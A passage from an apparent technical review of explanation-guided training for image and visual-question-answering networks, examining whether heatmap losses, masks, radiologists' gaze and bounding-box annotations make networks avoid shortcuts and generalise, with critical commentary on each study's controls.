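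There is some evidence that alignment changed which regions the network used. Accuracy from the marked regions alone rose by 12 points, although alignment does not train the network to answer from them alone. Plausibility also rose when Ying and colleagues scored it on keep-one-in maps, which remove every region except one and measure the effect on the answer. The improvement therefore carried over from a gradient-based attribution method to one based on removal. But the network also became more confident when it saw only irrelevant regions, and better grounding should make it less confident.

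The removal scores can be misleading because networks adapt to missing regions. Removing random regions during training, without annotations, raised accuracy on the marked regions from 48.82% to 73.59%. Using the uncertainty term alone cut confidence on irrelevant regions to 4.16%, but accuracy on the relevant regions fell to 10.75%. The network had apparently learned to produce low-confidence answers whenever regions were missing.

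The terms also overlap, since adding alignment to sufficiency raised accuracy on shifted data by only 0.72 points. The full method, which adds uncertainty and invariance, gained another 2.15 points, but it also switched to plain gradients, which worked best with all four terms.

To test which terms depend on the content of the annotations, Ying and colleagues gave random annotations to one term at a time and kept the human ones for the other three. Shifted accuracy fell from 43.78% to 36.70% with random annotations for sufficiency, to 39.58% for alignment and to 41.87% for uncertainty. For invariance it was 44.20%, no worse than with human annotations. The effect of penalizing gradients in unmarked regions evidently did not depend on which regions people had left unmarked, and the penalty may have helped by smoothing the network. The 4.2-point loss for alignment is good evidence that content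 matters, but it overstates what correct annotations add, because wrong ones can do harm of their own. Ying and colleagues did not test alignment alone with random annotations, which would have been the closest repeat of the control that HINT failed.

### Plausible maps and correct answers

VisFIS was the most accurate method, but its maps agreed less with people than the plain network's did (22.67 against 28.82). These plausibility scores come from keep-one-in maps, so the same may not be true of the plain gradients that VisFIS optimised. Still, the result shows that a network can become more accurate without its map looking better. Across all the UpDn networks trained on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14 ± 0.19.

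Ying and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they looked at individual predictions and took faithfulness into account. They measured a map's faithfulness by how well the network kept its confidence in its answer when only the map's highest-ranked regions were left, and by how much confidence it lost when those regions were removed. For each question, they averaged the change over the top 10%, 25% and 50% of regions. They counted a map as highly faithful on the first measure if keeping only its top regions lowered confidence by less than one percentage point, which was true of 53% of the predictions.

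They then fitted trend lines to about 4 million predictions. When the map was highly faithful, the answer was correct about 90% of the time if the map was also as plausible as possible, and about 12.5% of the time if it was as implausible as possible. When the map was unfaithful, plausibility had almost no relation to whether the answer was correct. This is expected if maps matter only because they show what the network uses.

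Ying and colleagues suggest that supervision works by making faithful maps more plausible, but they acknowledge that their evidence is a correlation. A question about one large object may be easy both to answer and to explain, so the question's difficulty could produce both results. The 90% and 12.5% are also the ends of fitted curves, not averages for groups of questions. Supervision did not generally make maps more faithful. With or without it, networks that did better on one of the two measures mostly did worse on the other, and only the combination of sufficiency and uncertainty stood out as better on both.

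### Why a flat gradient is not enough

Ying and colleagues got their best results by combining gradient losses with the removal of regions. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) give a reason a gradient penalty may fall short even when the gradient is computed correctly and nobody is trying to falsify it. The penalty controls the slope of the model's output at the training images, but whether the model uses a feature depends on how the output responds when that feature changes by a large amount.

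An invented function makes the difference concrete. Let $z$ be the strength of a shortcut, with training pictures at $z=0$, $1$ and $2$, and let the output be

$$f(z)=z-\frac{\sin(2\pi z)}{2\pi},\qquad f'(z)=1-\cos(2\pi z).$$

The output rises in steps from 0 to 1 to 2 as the shortcut gets stronger, and every training picture lies on a flat step. The slope there is zero, so the gradient penalty is also zero, even though the output depends on the shortcut.

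Heo, Piratla and colleagues prove a related result for Gaussian processes, a method of fitting curves in which a length scale controls how quickly the curve may bend. Even if the fitted function has zero slope in the shortcut's direction at every training point, its output can change by an amount that grows with the change in the shortcut. Only a long length scale, which makes the whole function smooth, keeps that change small. In a neural network, one can usually impose such smoothness only on the whole function, which also flattens its response to the object.

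Their alternative alters the irrelevant pixels during training and requires the right answer anyway:

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell(f(x),y)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),y\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, $m$ is 1 on pixels marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, and $\kappa$ limits how far each pixel may change. The maximum corresponds to the most damaging change within that limit, which a few steps of gradient ascent on the pixels can approximate. On the staircase, a change of up to 1 in $z$ would reveal the dependence immediately. For Gaussian processes, there is a proven upper bound on how much the output can change. This bound shrinks as training covers more of the shortcut's possible values, without any extra smoothing.

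An image may have too many irrelevant pixels for this approach to cover. Heo, Piratla and colleagues work out a linear case in which $D$ irrelevant features each equal the correct output exactly, and one relevant feature equals the output plus noise of variance $1/K$. When training adds independent random noise to the irrelevant features, the relevant feature gets a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K=10$, that is 0.5 for 10 irrelevant features but only 0.01 for 1,000. The model can still use the irrelevant features because averaging them cancels the added noise.

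The experiments compare three approaches: the penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons*, worst-case changes, and both together. The table shows accuracy for the group where it is lowest. For digits, for example, each digit is a group, and for skin lesions the groups are cancers, harmless lesions with a coloured patch, and harmless lesions without one.

| Training | Decoy digits | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
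|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Worst-case changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The decoy here fills half the picture and swaps sides with the digit at random, which makes it much harder to ignore than the grey square in the original Decoy MNIST. Neither method overcame it alone, and the gradients suggest why. The gradient penalty almost eliminated sensitivity to the decoy, with a median of 0.0023, but it also reduced sensitivity to the digit, so the decoy still had about a quarter of the digit's influence. With a related method that perturbs the irrelevant pixels within guaranteed bounds, the decoy had only 5% of the digit's influence, but absolute sensitivity to the decoy was still 6.7.

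The gradient penalty also lowered accuracy in some other tests. On skin lesions, it raised accuracy for harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1% but lowered it for cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. On a small set of ImageNet photographs, it lowered overall accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, while the combined method lowered it only to 94.6%.

These tests somewhat favour the perturbation methods. The plant test replaces the background with an average colour, which is similar to the altered backgrounds these networks were trained to tolerate. The researchers also chose settings for the decoy task using validation pictures with a mismatched decoy, which a developer unaware of the shortcut would not have. The main comparison also doesn't include scrambled masks. Even so, the large differences between methods that receive the same masks are hard to explain except by how each method uses them.

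### Tests that networks can pass without grounding

If relying on the right regions helps a network under distribution shift, then measuring that reliance should help predict the network's accuracy under shift. Ying and colleagues tested this on 100 UpDn networks trained on CLEVR-XAI. On ordinary questions, they measured each network's accuracy from the marked regions alone, its confidence without them, and how often its answer stayed the same when unmarked regions were added or removed. They fitted a model to these measurements from 90 networks at a time and used it to predict how accurate the other 10 would be under shift.

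Ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy under shift. Adding the three reasoning measures lowered this to 0.852, and adding plausibility and faithfulness gave 0.861. The networks' average confidence was more useful, with a correlation of 0.907. The reasoning measures did no better for VQA-HAT or LXMERT. They helped a little on GQA, where the correlation rose from 0.859 to 0.875. Ying and colleagues conclude that they cannot recommend these measures for predicting accuracy under shift, although they still consider them reasonable goals.

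The measures may be poor, since a model's getting used to missing regions inflates them. The shifted tests may also be flawed. Reich and Schultz checked GQA and VQA-HAT splits made with the procedure from VisFIS and found, as on VQA-CP, that most correct answers came with bad grounding. On GQA, plain UpDn answered 29.7% of the shifted questions correctly with bad grounding and 14.9% correctly with good grounding.

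They argue that a correct answer should require both grounding and reasoning, so a proper test should have almost no correct answers with bad grounding. To build such a test, they took GQA questions whose answer is an object, such as "cat", and replaced the cat in the network's input with up to ten other animals, one at a time. This is easy because the input again consists of word vectors. The question stays the same but the correct answer changes to "dog" or "bird", so guessing from the question alone fails. The resulting test, GQA-AUG, has about 156,000 altered examples made from 16,000 originals.

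Plain UpDn answered 40.1% of the original questions correctly but only 16.3% of the altered ones. Correcting wrong and missing objects in the training inputs, as in their other study, raised accuracy on the altered questions to 64.4% and barely changed accuracy on the originals (41.7%). The share of altered questions with good grounding rose from 27% to 66%. LXMERT and two other networks also improved by about 39 to 48 points.

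Reich and Schultz made this improvement without a heatmap loss, and it would not have shown up on an ordinary test. The networks learned to use the right objects once those objects were reliably present in the training data. Since the correction and the test both edit word vectors, some of the gain could come from familiarity with clean inputs, and the gain may be smaller with real visual features.

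### Networks that take a known shortcut

In most of these experiments, researchers have to infer what the network uses. For *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) instead trained one network to reason about positions and another to take a shortcut, then tested whether the networks' heatmaps could be used to tell them apart. Their pictures are grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as "How many blue pentagons are left of the red circle?"

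The two training sets differ in where the other blue pentagons appear. In the grounded set, some lie outside the region to the left of the circle, so counting every blue pentagon gives the wrong number. In the shortcut set, none do, so a network can answer correctly by counting them all and ignoring the circle. Both networks use the same transformer architecture and learned to draw boxes around the objects named in a phrase before they learned to answer questions.

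The shortcut network correctly answered all the questions on its own kind of picture and 49% of those on the grounded pictures. On sparse grids, its accuracy fell to 8% for counting questions with two reference objects. It still answered questions without a spatial relation perfectly, so it could recognise the shapes. The grounded network correctly answered 98% to 100% of each type of question.

A heatmap loss on the pentagons would not have prevented this shortcut, because the pentagons are relevant and the network already uses them. It does not use the circle or the words "left of". Supervising locations can keep a network from using irrelevant regions, but the network can still misuse the relevant ones. The training with boxes may be an example of this, but it is unclear how much location training the shortcut network received. The main text describes the same losses for both networks,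 while an appendix mentions adjusting the box loss to make the networks differ.

Belsare and colleagues then applied several methods that explain how networks combine pictures and text. One measure was the share of the heatmap that falls on the objects the question concerns, including reference objects such as the circle. With MultiViz, a gradient-based method, this share was about 44% for both networks. With MultiSHAP, which hides parts of the picture and the question in many combinations, it was 61.6% for the grounded network and 68.9% for the shortcut network. These heatmaps would make the shortcut network look at least as well grounded as the other.

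The MultiSHAP comparison is not quite fair, because each network's average appears to come from its own kind of picture. MultiSHAP tends to highlight every object that matches the description, and only the grounded pictures contain matching objects in the wrong place. So the higher score may reflect easier pictures rather than a preference for the shortcut. The grids are also much simpler than photographs, and the experiment did not include Grad-CAM. But moving the extra pentagons immediately revealed a shortcut that the network's heatmaps barely showed.

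## Medical images: planted shortcuts and clinicians' markings

The shortcut network in GridVQA-X used relevant objects in the wrong way, but a shortcut in medical images may not have a location. Two hospitals can produce X-rays that differ slightly across the whole image, and if most of the sick patients in the training data come from one hospital, a network can predict disease by recognising the hospital. Viviano and colleagues planted shortcuts like this in chest X-rays and trained networks to ignore everything outside a mask. Their results made them doubt the common assumption they had started from, that a network which generalises well has a heatmap on the right anatomy.

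### Penalising gradients or activations

GradMask is a heatmap loss on the input gradient. Write $x$ for the picture, $m$ for a mask that is 1 inside the relevant region and 0 outside, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ for the scores of the two classes. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradMask}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\Big\lVert(1-m)\odot\frac{\partial\lvert s_1-s_0\rvert}{\partial x}\Big\rVert_2 .$$

The loss from *Right for the Right Reasons* uses log probabilities, while GradMask uses the difference between two scores. Anything added equally to both scores cancels out in that difference, as in DiffGradCAM.

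ActDiff, which Viviano and colleagues introduced, does not use a heatmap. It runs the network on the intact picture and on a copy whose pixels outside the mask are in random order, then penalises the distance between the internal activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ActDiff}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\lVert a(x)-a(\tilde x)\rVert_2,\qquad \tilde x=m\odot x+(1-m)\odot\text{shuffle}(x).$$

Here $a$ is the output of a layer near the end of the network. If the distance is zero, both pictures get the same class scores, so shuffling the surroundings cannot change the prediction. This constrains what the network uses, at least on the training pictures. But shuffling changes only the arrangement of the pixels, not their values, so a network can satisfy ActDiff while using the average brightness of the surroundings.

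As a control, the researchers trained an ordinary classifier only on the shuffled copies and tested it on whole pictures. A fourth method trained a second network to detect from the main network's activations whether a picture was masked, and trained the main network to prevent this.

A ResNet-18 was trained ten times with each method and evaluated by AUC, which here is the probability that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. An AUC below the chance level of 0.5 means the network tends to rank healthy patients above sick ones.

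For a mask of n pixels, a heatmap's score was the IoU between the mask and the heatmap's n highest-ranked pixels. The chance level therefore depends on the size of the mask. Random pixels give an IoU of about 0.33 if the mask covers half the picture and about 0.05 if it covers a tenth, so scores can be compared within a test but not between tests.

They computed these scores for the input gradient, which GradMask optimises, and for two other kinds of map. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Occlusion blanks one square of a 15 by 15 grid at a time and records the change in the model's output. It is the most independent check on GradMask because it uses no gradients.

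### Crosses and a box

In the simplest test, a network trained on 500 artificial pictures had to tell those with one cross from those with two. The pictures also contained a small box that switched corners between training and testing. The ordinary network learned the box instead of the crosses and scored an AUC of 0.

Training on masked pictures solved the task, as did ActDiff and the adversarial method, although the adversarial method had trouble converging. GradMask stopped the network from relying on the box, but its training was unstable and it never reached the best performance.

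The heatmaps of the network trained on masked pictures still highlighted the box, even though this network generalised well. Its training pictures never showed the box in its place, so it could not have learned which corner went with which class. It may have responded to the box's edges, which resemble parts of a cross, without this changing its answer. Anyone judging the network by its heatmaps would have wrongly rejected it.

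Across all the runs in this test, networks with better maps did tend to generalise better. That relationship disappeared in real X-rays.

### Two hospitals and two views

For the hospital test, Viviano and colleagues combined two public chest X-ray collections, PadChest and NIH, and trained networks to detect an enlarged heart. In the 5,542 training images, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from PadChest and 90% of the healthy patients came from NIH. The validation and test sets reversed these proportions. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, because networks trained on combined data often highlight the patient's shoulder.

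The view test used pneumonia X-rays from the RSNA challenge, on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the affected areas. A chest X-ray has one of two views, depending on whether the beam passes from back to front or from front to back. In the 2,696 training images, 90% of the pneumonia cases had one view, and in the validation and test sets 90% had the other.

Each cell below lists the test AUC, then the IoU of the integrated-gradients map. The columns without a shortcut show results for networks trained and tested on data with no such correlation.

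| Training | Hospital shortcut | No hospital shortcut | View shortcut | No view shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.20 / 0.05 | 0.76 / 0.10 |
| Masked pictures only | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.90 / 0.39 | 0.56 / 0.08 | 0.50 / 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.68 / 0.02 | 0.60 / 0.05 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.92 / 0.40 | 0.62 / 0.05 | 0.65 / 0.04 |
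| GradMask | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.94 / 0.48 | 0.49 / 0.08 | 0.75 / 0.11 |

In the hospital test, ActDiff and GradMask moved the maps well away from the edges. The IoU of the occlusion maps also rose, from 0.41 to 0.62 for ActDiff and 0.50 for GradMask, so these networks probably relied more on the centre of the picture. But the shortcut had lowered the ordinary network's AUC by 0.23, and ActDiff recovered only 0.03 of that and GradMask 0.04. Over ten runs, these gains are about 1.6 and 2.2 standard errors. Training on masked pictures recovered the most, 0.07, but barely changed the map.

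A network's heatmap can move to the marked region while the network still depends mostly on the shortcut. This is partly because the circular mask contains the lungs, ribs and spine as well as the heart, so a higher IoU shows only that the heatmap moved from the edge of the image towards the middle.

In the view test, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the IoU of its integrated-gradients map fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask raised the IoU of the map it optimised from 0.10 to 0.17, but its occlusion score stayed at 0.08. GradMask's AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. A network can get this score by learning nothing that carries over, or by using both the disease and the view so that their effects cancel out when the correlation is reversed.

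Viviano and colleagues also compared average heatmaps for correct and incorrect predictions. The two looked clearly different for the pictures of crosses but not for the X-rays, so a clinician could not have used these average maps to tell when the network was wrong.

### Shortcuts without a location

Their explanation is that a mask controls where evidence comes from, but a shortcut may also exist inside the mask. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so a filter that learns a pattern inside the mask can also respond to it outside. Some shortcuts also affect the whole image. In the view test, the average difference between sick and healthy patients covered the lungs, shoulders and torso.

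A small invented example shows how a perfect map can go with useless predictions. Divide an X-ray into four cells, with the heart at the top left. An enlarged heart has the value 3 and a normal one has the value 1, and the other cells are 0. One hospital's scanner adds 2 to every cell. In training, all the sick patients come from that hospital and all the healthy ones come from another:

$$\text{sick}=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{healthy}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

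A network that uses only the heart cell separates these perfectly. Its gradient is zero outside the heart, so the GradMask penalty is zero and its map matches the annotation. Now swap the hospitals:

$$\text{sick}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{healthy}=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The heart cell is 3 in both pictures, so the network cannot tell them apart.

A better network would subtract the bottom-right cell from the heart cell. This gives 3 for the sick patient and 1 for the healthy one at either hospital. But that network uses a cell outside the mask, so GradMask penalises it and it gets a lower IoU score. ActDiff does not penalise it, because the three outer cells are equal and shuffling them leaves the image unchanged.

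The example also shows that relying *more* on the surroundings can be the right solution, because the network can use them as a reference to correct for the scanner's effect. It is not known whether the ActDiff networks did anything similar, but that would fit with their better accuracy and worse maps in the view test.

### Which pictures choose the settings

Without a shortcut, ActDiff reduced the AUC in the hospital test from 0.93 to 0.63, with a large spread between runs. Viviano and colleagues suspected that even the smallest $\lambda$ in their search was too large. A second search, allowing values down to $10^{-16}$, restored the AUC to 0.93, but only by practically switching ActDiff off. The same search did not help in the view test without a shortcut, where the AUC was 0.61.

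With the view shortcut, this second search raised the AUC slightly to 0.71, using a $\lambda$ of about $10^{-12}$. The researchers suggest that the small boxes make the penalty powerful even at tiny values. But a penalty multiplied by a trillionth seems too weak to lift the AUC from 0.20 to 0.71. Unlike ordinary training, ActDiff also passes shuffled pictures through the network. ResNet-18's normalisation layers keep running averages of the pictures they process, and the shuffled pictures could change these averages whatever the value of $\lambda$. The researchers didn't test this, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the penalty.

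The choice of validation pictures mattered even more. In the main experiments, the validation set had the reversed shortcut, unlike ordinary held-out data. Viviano and colleagues repeated the experiments with the same shortcut in the validation and training pictures, $\lambda$ fixed at 1 and five runs per method:

| Training | Hospital: validation → test AUC | View: validation → test AUC |
|---|---|---|
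| Ordinary | 0.96 → 0.64 | 0.92 → 0.37 |
| Masked pictures only | 0.93 → 0.78 | 0.57 → 0.43 |
| ActDiff | 0.97 → 0.69 | 0.83 → 0.33 |
| GradMask | 0.98 → 0.74 | 0.92 → 0.37 |

ActDiff's gain on the view shortcut disappeared. Its $\lambda$ changed only from 1.6 to 1 and its learning rate stayed the same, so the likelier cause is the validation images, which also determine which training checkpoint is kept. But in the hospital test, GradMask and masked training still improved on the ordinary network.

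Developers should take validation data from a different environment, such as another hospital. They do not need to know what the shortcut is, as long as it is unlikely to work the same way there.

Viviano and colleagues reached their negative conclusion using small training sets and very large shifts, and they caution that the link between maps and generalisation could be stronger in other settings. The loss from *Right for the Right Reasons* was also barely tested in the X-ray experiments with shortcuts, because the search yielded the smallest weight allowed.

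### Coarse boxes and seven losses

Two studies from 2026 train models on boxes that radiologists drew for VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays. A box around a lesion usually contains healthy tissue as well, so both studies penalise evidence outside the box but do not require the heatmap to fill it.

Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect seven findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Each finding had its own yes-or-no network, with roughly 1,000 to 3,000 positive pictures and as many negative ones. For a diseased picture with a Grad-CAM map, the loss is the share of the map's strongest half that falls outside the boxes:

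$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}\hat H^{+}_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\hat H^{+}_{ij}}.$$

$M$ is 1 inside the boxes, and $\hat H^{+}$ is 1 where the map is in its top half and 0 elsewhere. As written, this loss could not train a model, because its hard cut-off passes no gradient. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in GAIN by using a soft mask. But the maps changed with the weight of the loss, so the software presumably kept some of the map's continuous values.

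The study compared seven scores for computing the Grad-CAM map. Three are $d$, $\lvert d\rvert$ and $d^2$, where $d=z_1-z_0$ is the difference between the raw scores for disease and health. Another three apply the same operations to the difference in probabilities, and the last is $z_1$ alone. With an ordinary baseline and four loss weights from 0.25 to 1, this gave 224 models, one per combination.

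Faruqui and Dubey report that the squared difference of raw scores gave the most consistent maps, while $z_1$ alone gave poor ones. The poor result for $z_1$ makes sense, because its map can change without the prediction changing, as in Lerma and Lucas's altered network. The ranking of the other six is harder to accept. Their gradients are

$$\frac{\partial\lvert d\rvert}{\partial f}=\text{sign}(d)\frac{\partial d}{\partial f},\qquad \frac{\partial d^2}{\partial f}=2d\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial f},\qquad \frac{\partial(p_1-p_0)}{\partial f}=\frac{1}{2}\,\text{sech}^2\!\Big(\frac{d}{2}\Big)\frac{\partial d}{\partial f}.$$

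Each score's gradient is the gradient of $d$ multiplied by a single number for the whole picture. Rescaling the map removes that number's size, so only its sign can matter. The sign is negative only for the squared and absolute scores, and only when the network wrongly ranks health above disease. All six scores should therefore produce the same map and the same loss for correctly classified pictures. The reported differences must come from misclassified pictures, rounding errors when probabilities approach 0 or 1, or chance variation between single runs.

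Adding the extra loss changed accuracy little. For fluid around the lungs, the best validation accuracy fell by about one percentage point. As the loss weight increased, the median test accuracy across all tasks stayed about the same, but the average fell slightly and the results became more variable.

As the loss weight increased, the share of the whole map inside the boxes rose, but the share of its strongest half inside the boxes fell. The second measure equals one minus the loss, so more weight on the loss should have raised it. Faruqui and Dubey interpret the fall as a trade-off between broad and concentrated maps, but it may instead mean that the training did not optimise the loss as stated.

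All of these measurements were made on the Grad-CAM map that the loss trained. No test uses X-rays from outside VinDr-CXR, and none removes the boxed region. The results therefore describe how the explanations look but don't establish what the networks use to make their predictions.

### A separate map for each finding

A chest X-ray often shows several abnormalities. If the loss combined all their boxes, it would not penalize an enlarged-heart map for highlighting fluid near the diaphragm. *Learning from the Right Regions*, by the same two researchers, therefore computes a separate Grad-CAM map for each finding present and compares it only with that finding's boxes. The loss again measures the share of strong evidence outside the boxes, this time counting every cell with at least half the map's maximum value. The method averages this loss within each finding and then across findings, so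 common findings do not dominate.

The study used 12,000 VinDr-CXR chest X-rays for training and 1,500 each for validation and testing, covering 14 findings. The table compares ordinary training to training with a loss weight of 1. F1 combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of actual findings that the network reports. Mean average precision measures how well the network ranks images for each finding. The last column gives the average share of a finding's heatmap that falls inside that finding's boxes.

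| Network | F1 | Mean average precision | Map inside boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.690 → 0.692 | 0.635 → 0.669 | 0.140 → 0.625 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.617 → 0.654 | 0.506 → 0.575 | 0.052 → 0.551 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.632 → 0.618 | 0.539 → 0.535 | 0.060 → 0.403 |
| Swin-B | 0.683 → 0.699 | 0.621 → 0.666 | 0.095 → 0.570 |

A loss weight of only 0.1 raised the share of the heatmap inside the boxes to 0.553 for EfficientNet-B1, and larger weights added little. Classification changed much less, with F1 varying by about 0.02 to 0.04 across loss weights. The study trained each configuration only once, so most of the changes in F1 could be chance. The gains in mean average precision are larger for three of the networks, but the study also did not measure their variation between runs.

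Overall accuracy is not very informative here because 1,060 of the 1,500 test pictures had none of the 14 findings. A network that never reported a finding would get 71% of the pictures completely right.

The loss could change both the feature channels and the Grad-CAM weights in EfficientNet-B1, but only the features in the three transformers, because the researchers held the transformers' Grad-CAM weights constant when differentiating the loss. Transformer features mix information from distant parts of the image, so a feature cell over the heart can contain evidence from elsewhere. A heatmap inside the box is therefore weak evidence that the prediction depends on the box's contents.

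The maps still failed in some cases. Some boxes were much smaller than a Grad-CAM cell, so the maps could not align closely with them. In one example of an enlarged heart, Swin-B's map extended onto the black padding around the X-ray.

Like the earlier study, this one uses only VinDr-CXR and scores only the kind of map it trained. It does not remove the boxed regions. The researchers plan to add repeated runs, other datasets and other attribution methods.

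### Radiologists' gaze as the annotation

Gaze recordings show where radiologists look, and researchers can collect them during normal reading. But radiologists also look at regions that turn out to be normal, and they do not all look in the same order. In *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), five radiologists read the same 41 X-rays. Their gaze paths agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically.

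Some methods train a map to match the gaze directly. *Eyes on the Image* (2025) uses a loss that combines squared error, two measures of how similar the distributions are, and the distance between their centres. The map comes from a small decoder attached to the network's combined features, not from Grad-CAM applied to the prediction. The decoder could therefore learn to reproduce gaze while the classifier still used something else.

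*Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) compares its network's predicted gaze maps with real ones and presents Grad-CAM pictures that highlight medically sensible areas. These comparisons measure plausibility. The results of Viviano and colleagues suggest that the pictures are poor evidence of how the network would perform at another hospital, though they might reassure a radiologist.

### Blacking out what nobody looked at

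*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) did test its networks on data from other institutions. Its method resembles the masked-picture control more than a heatmap loss. Five radiologists and three trainees each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. For every reading, the researchers kept a disc around each point where the reader's gaze rested, blurred the discs' edges and darkened everything else. They trained whole networks on these pictures, then retrained only the last layers on the original X-rays. At test time, the networks received whole X-rays and no gaze data.

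The task was to grade lung disease on a four-step scale in 2,897 other X-rays. The researchers trained seven architectures ten times each. The table below shows average gains, in percentage points, over networks trained without gaze. F1 is for the grading task, and the last two columns give the change in AUC for telling normal from abnormal X-rays in two external collections.

| Gaze used in training | F1 | SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | MIMIC-Eye |
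|---|---|---|---|
| One reader (average) | +1.87 | +0.03 | -1.40 |
| Three trainees | +5.85 | +1.93 | -0.45 |
| Five radiologists | +5.39 | +1.96 | -0.95 |
| Four radiologists, one trainee | +5.33 | +2.39 | -0.58 |
| All eight readers | +7.47 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

Every group of readers significantly improved F1 and AUC on SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA, although the external tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons. On MIMIC-Eye, no group differed significantly from the baseline, and single readers lowered the AUC on average. The radiologist whose gaze gave the largest gain on the original task ranked last among the eight readers in both external tests, so success at one hospital was a poor guide to which annotations would help at another.

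Groups may have helped partly because one reader's gaze left too little of the X-ray visible. The gaze of a reader without computer assistance covered 20.6% of the picture on average, while all eight together covered 45.1%. A larger group also provides more training pictures, but that cannot fully explain the benefit, because the five radiologists supplied 68% more pictures than the three trainees, yet networks trained on the radiologists' pictures gained slightly less.

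The comparison with no gaze is weaker than it looks in the table. The baseline trained only the last layers, while every gaze version also trained the rest of the network. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that this mixes the effects of gaze and extra training. A fairer baseline would train the whole network on the 80 X-rays without darkening them. The study also lacked a scrambled-annotation control, which could use gaze recorded on a different patient's X-ray.

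The results also depended on the architecture. F1 rose by 7.8 to 14.8 points for the convolutional networks with all eight readers, but barely changed for Swin and fell for the vision transformer. The study did not examine heatmaps or remove regions from the test pictures, so its results don't show whether the networks came to use the areas that readers had inspected.

In four of the nine readings, the radiologists had help from an earlier AI model, and in two of those they saw its Grad-CAM map beside the X-ray. With assistance, a single reader's gaze kept only 10.3% of the image. Some of the "human" gaze annotation may therefore reflect where the earlier model's heatmap directed the radiologists' attention.

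*A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) comes closer to a scrambled-annotation control. It pretrains a network to predict parts of an X-ray in the order in which an expert looked at them. Replacing that order with a random one or a line-by-line scan substantially lowered performance on every dataset tested. This suggests that the expert order provides a benefit beyond that of dividing the image into a sequence. The result does not show whether the classifier relies on the regions that radiologists consider relevant.

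### Better accuracy without a more human map

*CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) collected annotations on a much larger scale. For 50,312 X-rays, 501 radiologists and trainees traced what they were looking at with a mouse cursor while explaining their reasoning aloud. Cursor traces are more deliberate than eye movements, so they are not equivalent to gaze.

The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that takes images as input and outputs text. One version learned from the written reasoning alone, and the other also learned from the traced coordinates. Neither version used a heatmap loss in training. The researchers tested both on 300 X-rays from each of two other collections, NIH and MIMIC-CXR.

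Overall accuracy rose from 52.3% without the coordinates to 62.7% with them. Almost all of the gain came from MIMIC-CXR, where accuracy rose from 40.3% to 59.0%. On NIH, it rose only from 64.3% to 66.3%. Within MIMIC-CXR, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 68.7% on normal X-rays, but only from 45.3% to 49.3% on diseased ones. The main change was therefore fewer false alarms, which is valuable but does not necessarily mean the model got better at finding disease in the right place.

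Coordinate training did not make the Grad-CAM maps match radiologists' traces more closely. The average adjusted correlation was 0.083 without the training and -0.004 with it. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the coordinates improved the model's behaviour without making it search like a radiologist. Alternatively, Grad-CAM may poorly describe a model that writes a long answer. The low correlation alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

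In a more direct test, the researchers blacked out the region that defines each disease and counted how often the model still reported the disease. It did so in 6% of cases without coordinate training and 4% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The original model did so in 19.6% of cases, so training on radiologists' reasoning may have made the model rely more on the relevant region, but the coordinates did not clearly add to this.

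Even the low percentages need careful interpretation, because every model still reported a disease every time when given no picture. The model may also have reacted to the black rectangle itself. Blacking out an irrelevant region of the same size would help separate these effects.

A different experiment in the study gave models search paths as text at test time, with random coordinates as a control. When the original Qwen model had missed every disease in an image, a focused search path led it to a correct finding in 70% of cases, compared with 12% for random points. The locations clearly helped when the model received them with the question. The training experiment had no such control, so it is uncertain whether its 10-point gain in accuracy depended on where the radiologists had pointed.

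## Bounding boxes: comparing losses, layers and attribution methods

The experiments on boats, questions and X-rays each used a different loss, network and kind of annotation, so it is hard to tell how much each choice mattered. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) compared these choices systematically in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*. They trained three kinds of network with four heatmap losses at several depths, using bounding boxes because these take less work to draw than masks. Most of their results concern the heatmaps, but one experiment, with birds on the wrong background, tests which parts of the image the networks use.

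### Filling the box or staying inside it

A box around an object also contains some background. Rao and colleagues score a map by the share of its positive values that lies inside the box:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}A^{+}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}A^{+}_{ij}}.$$

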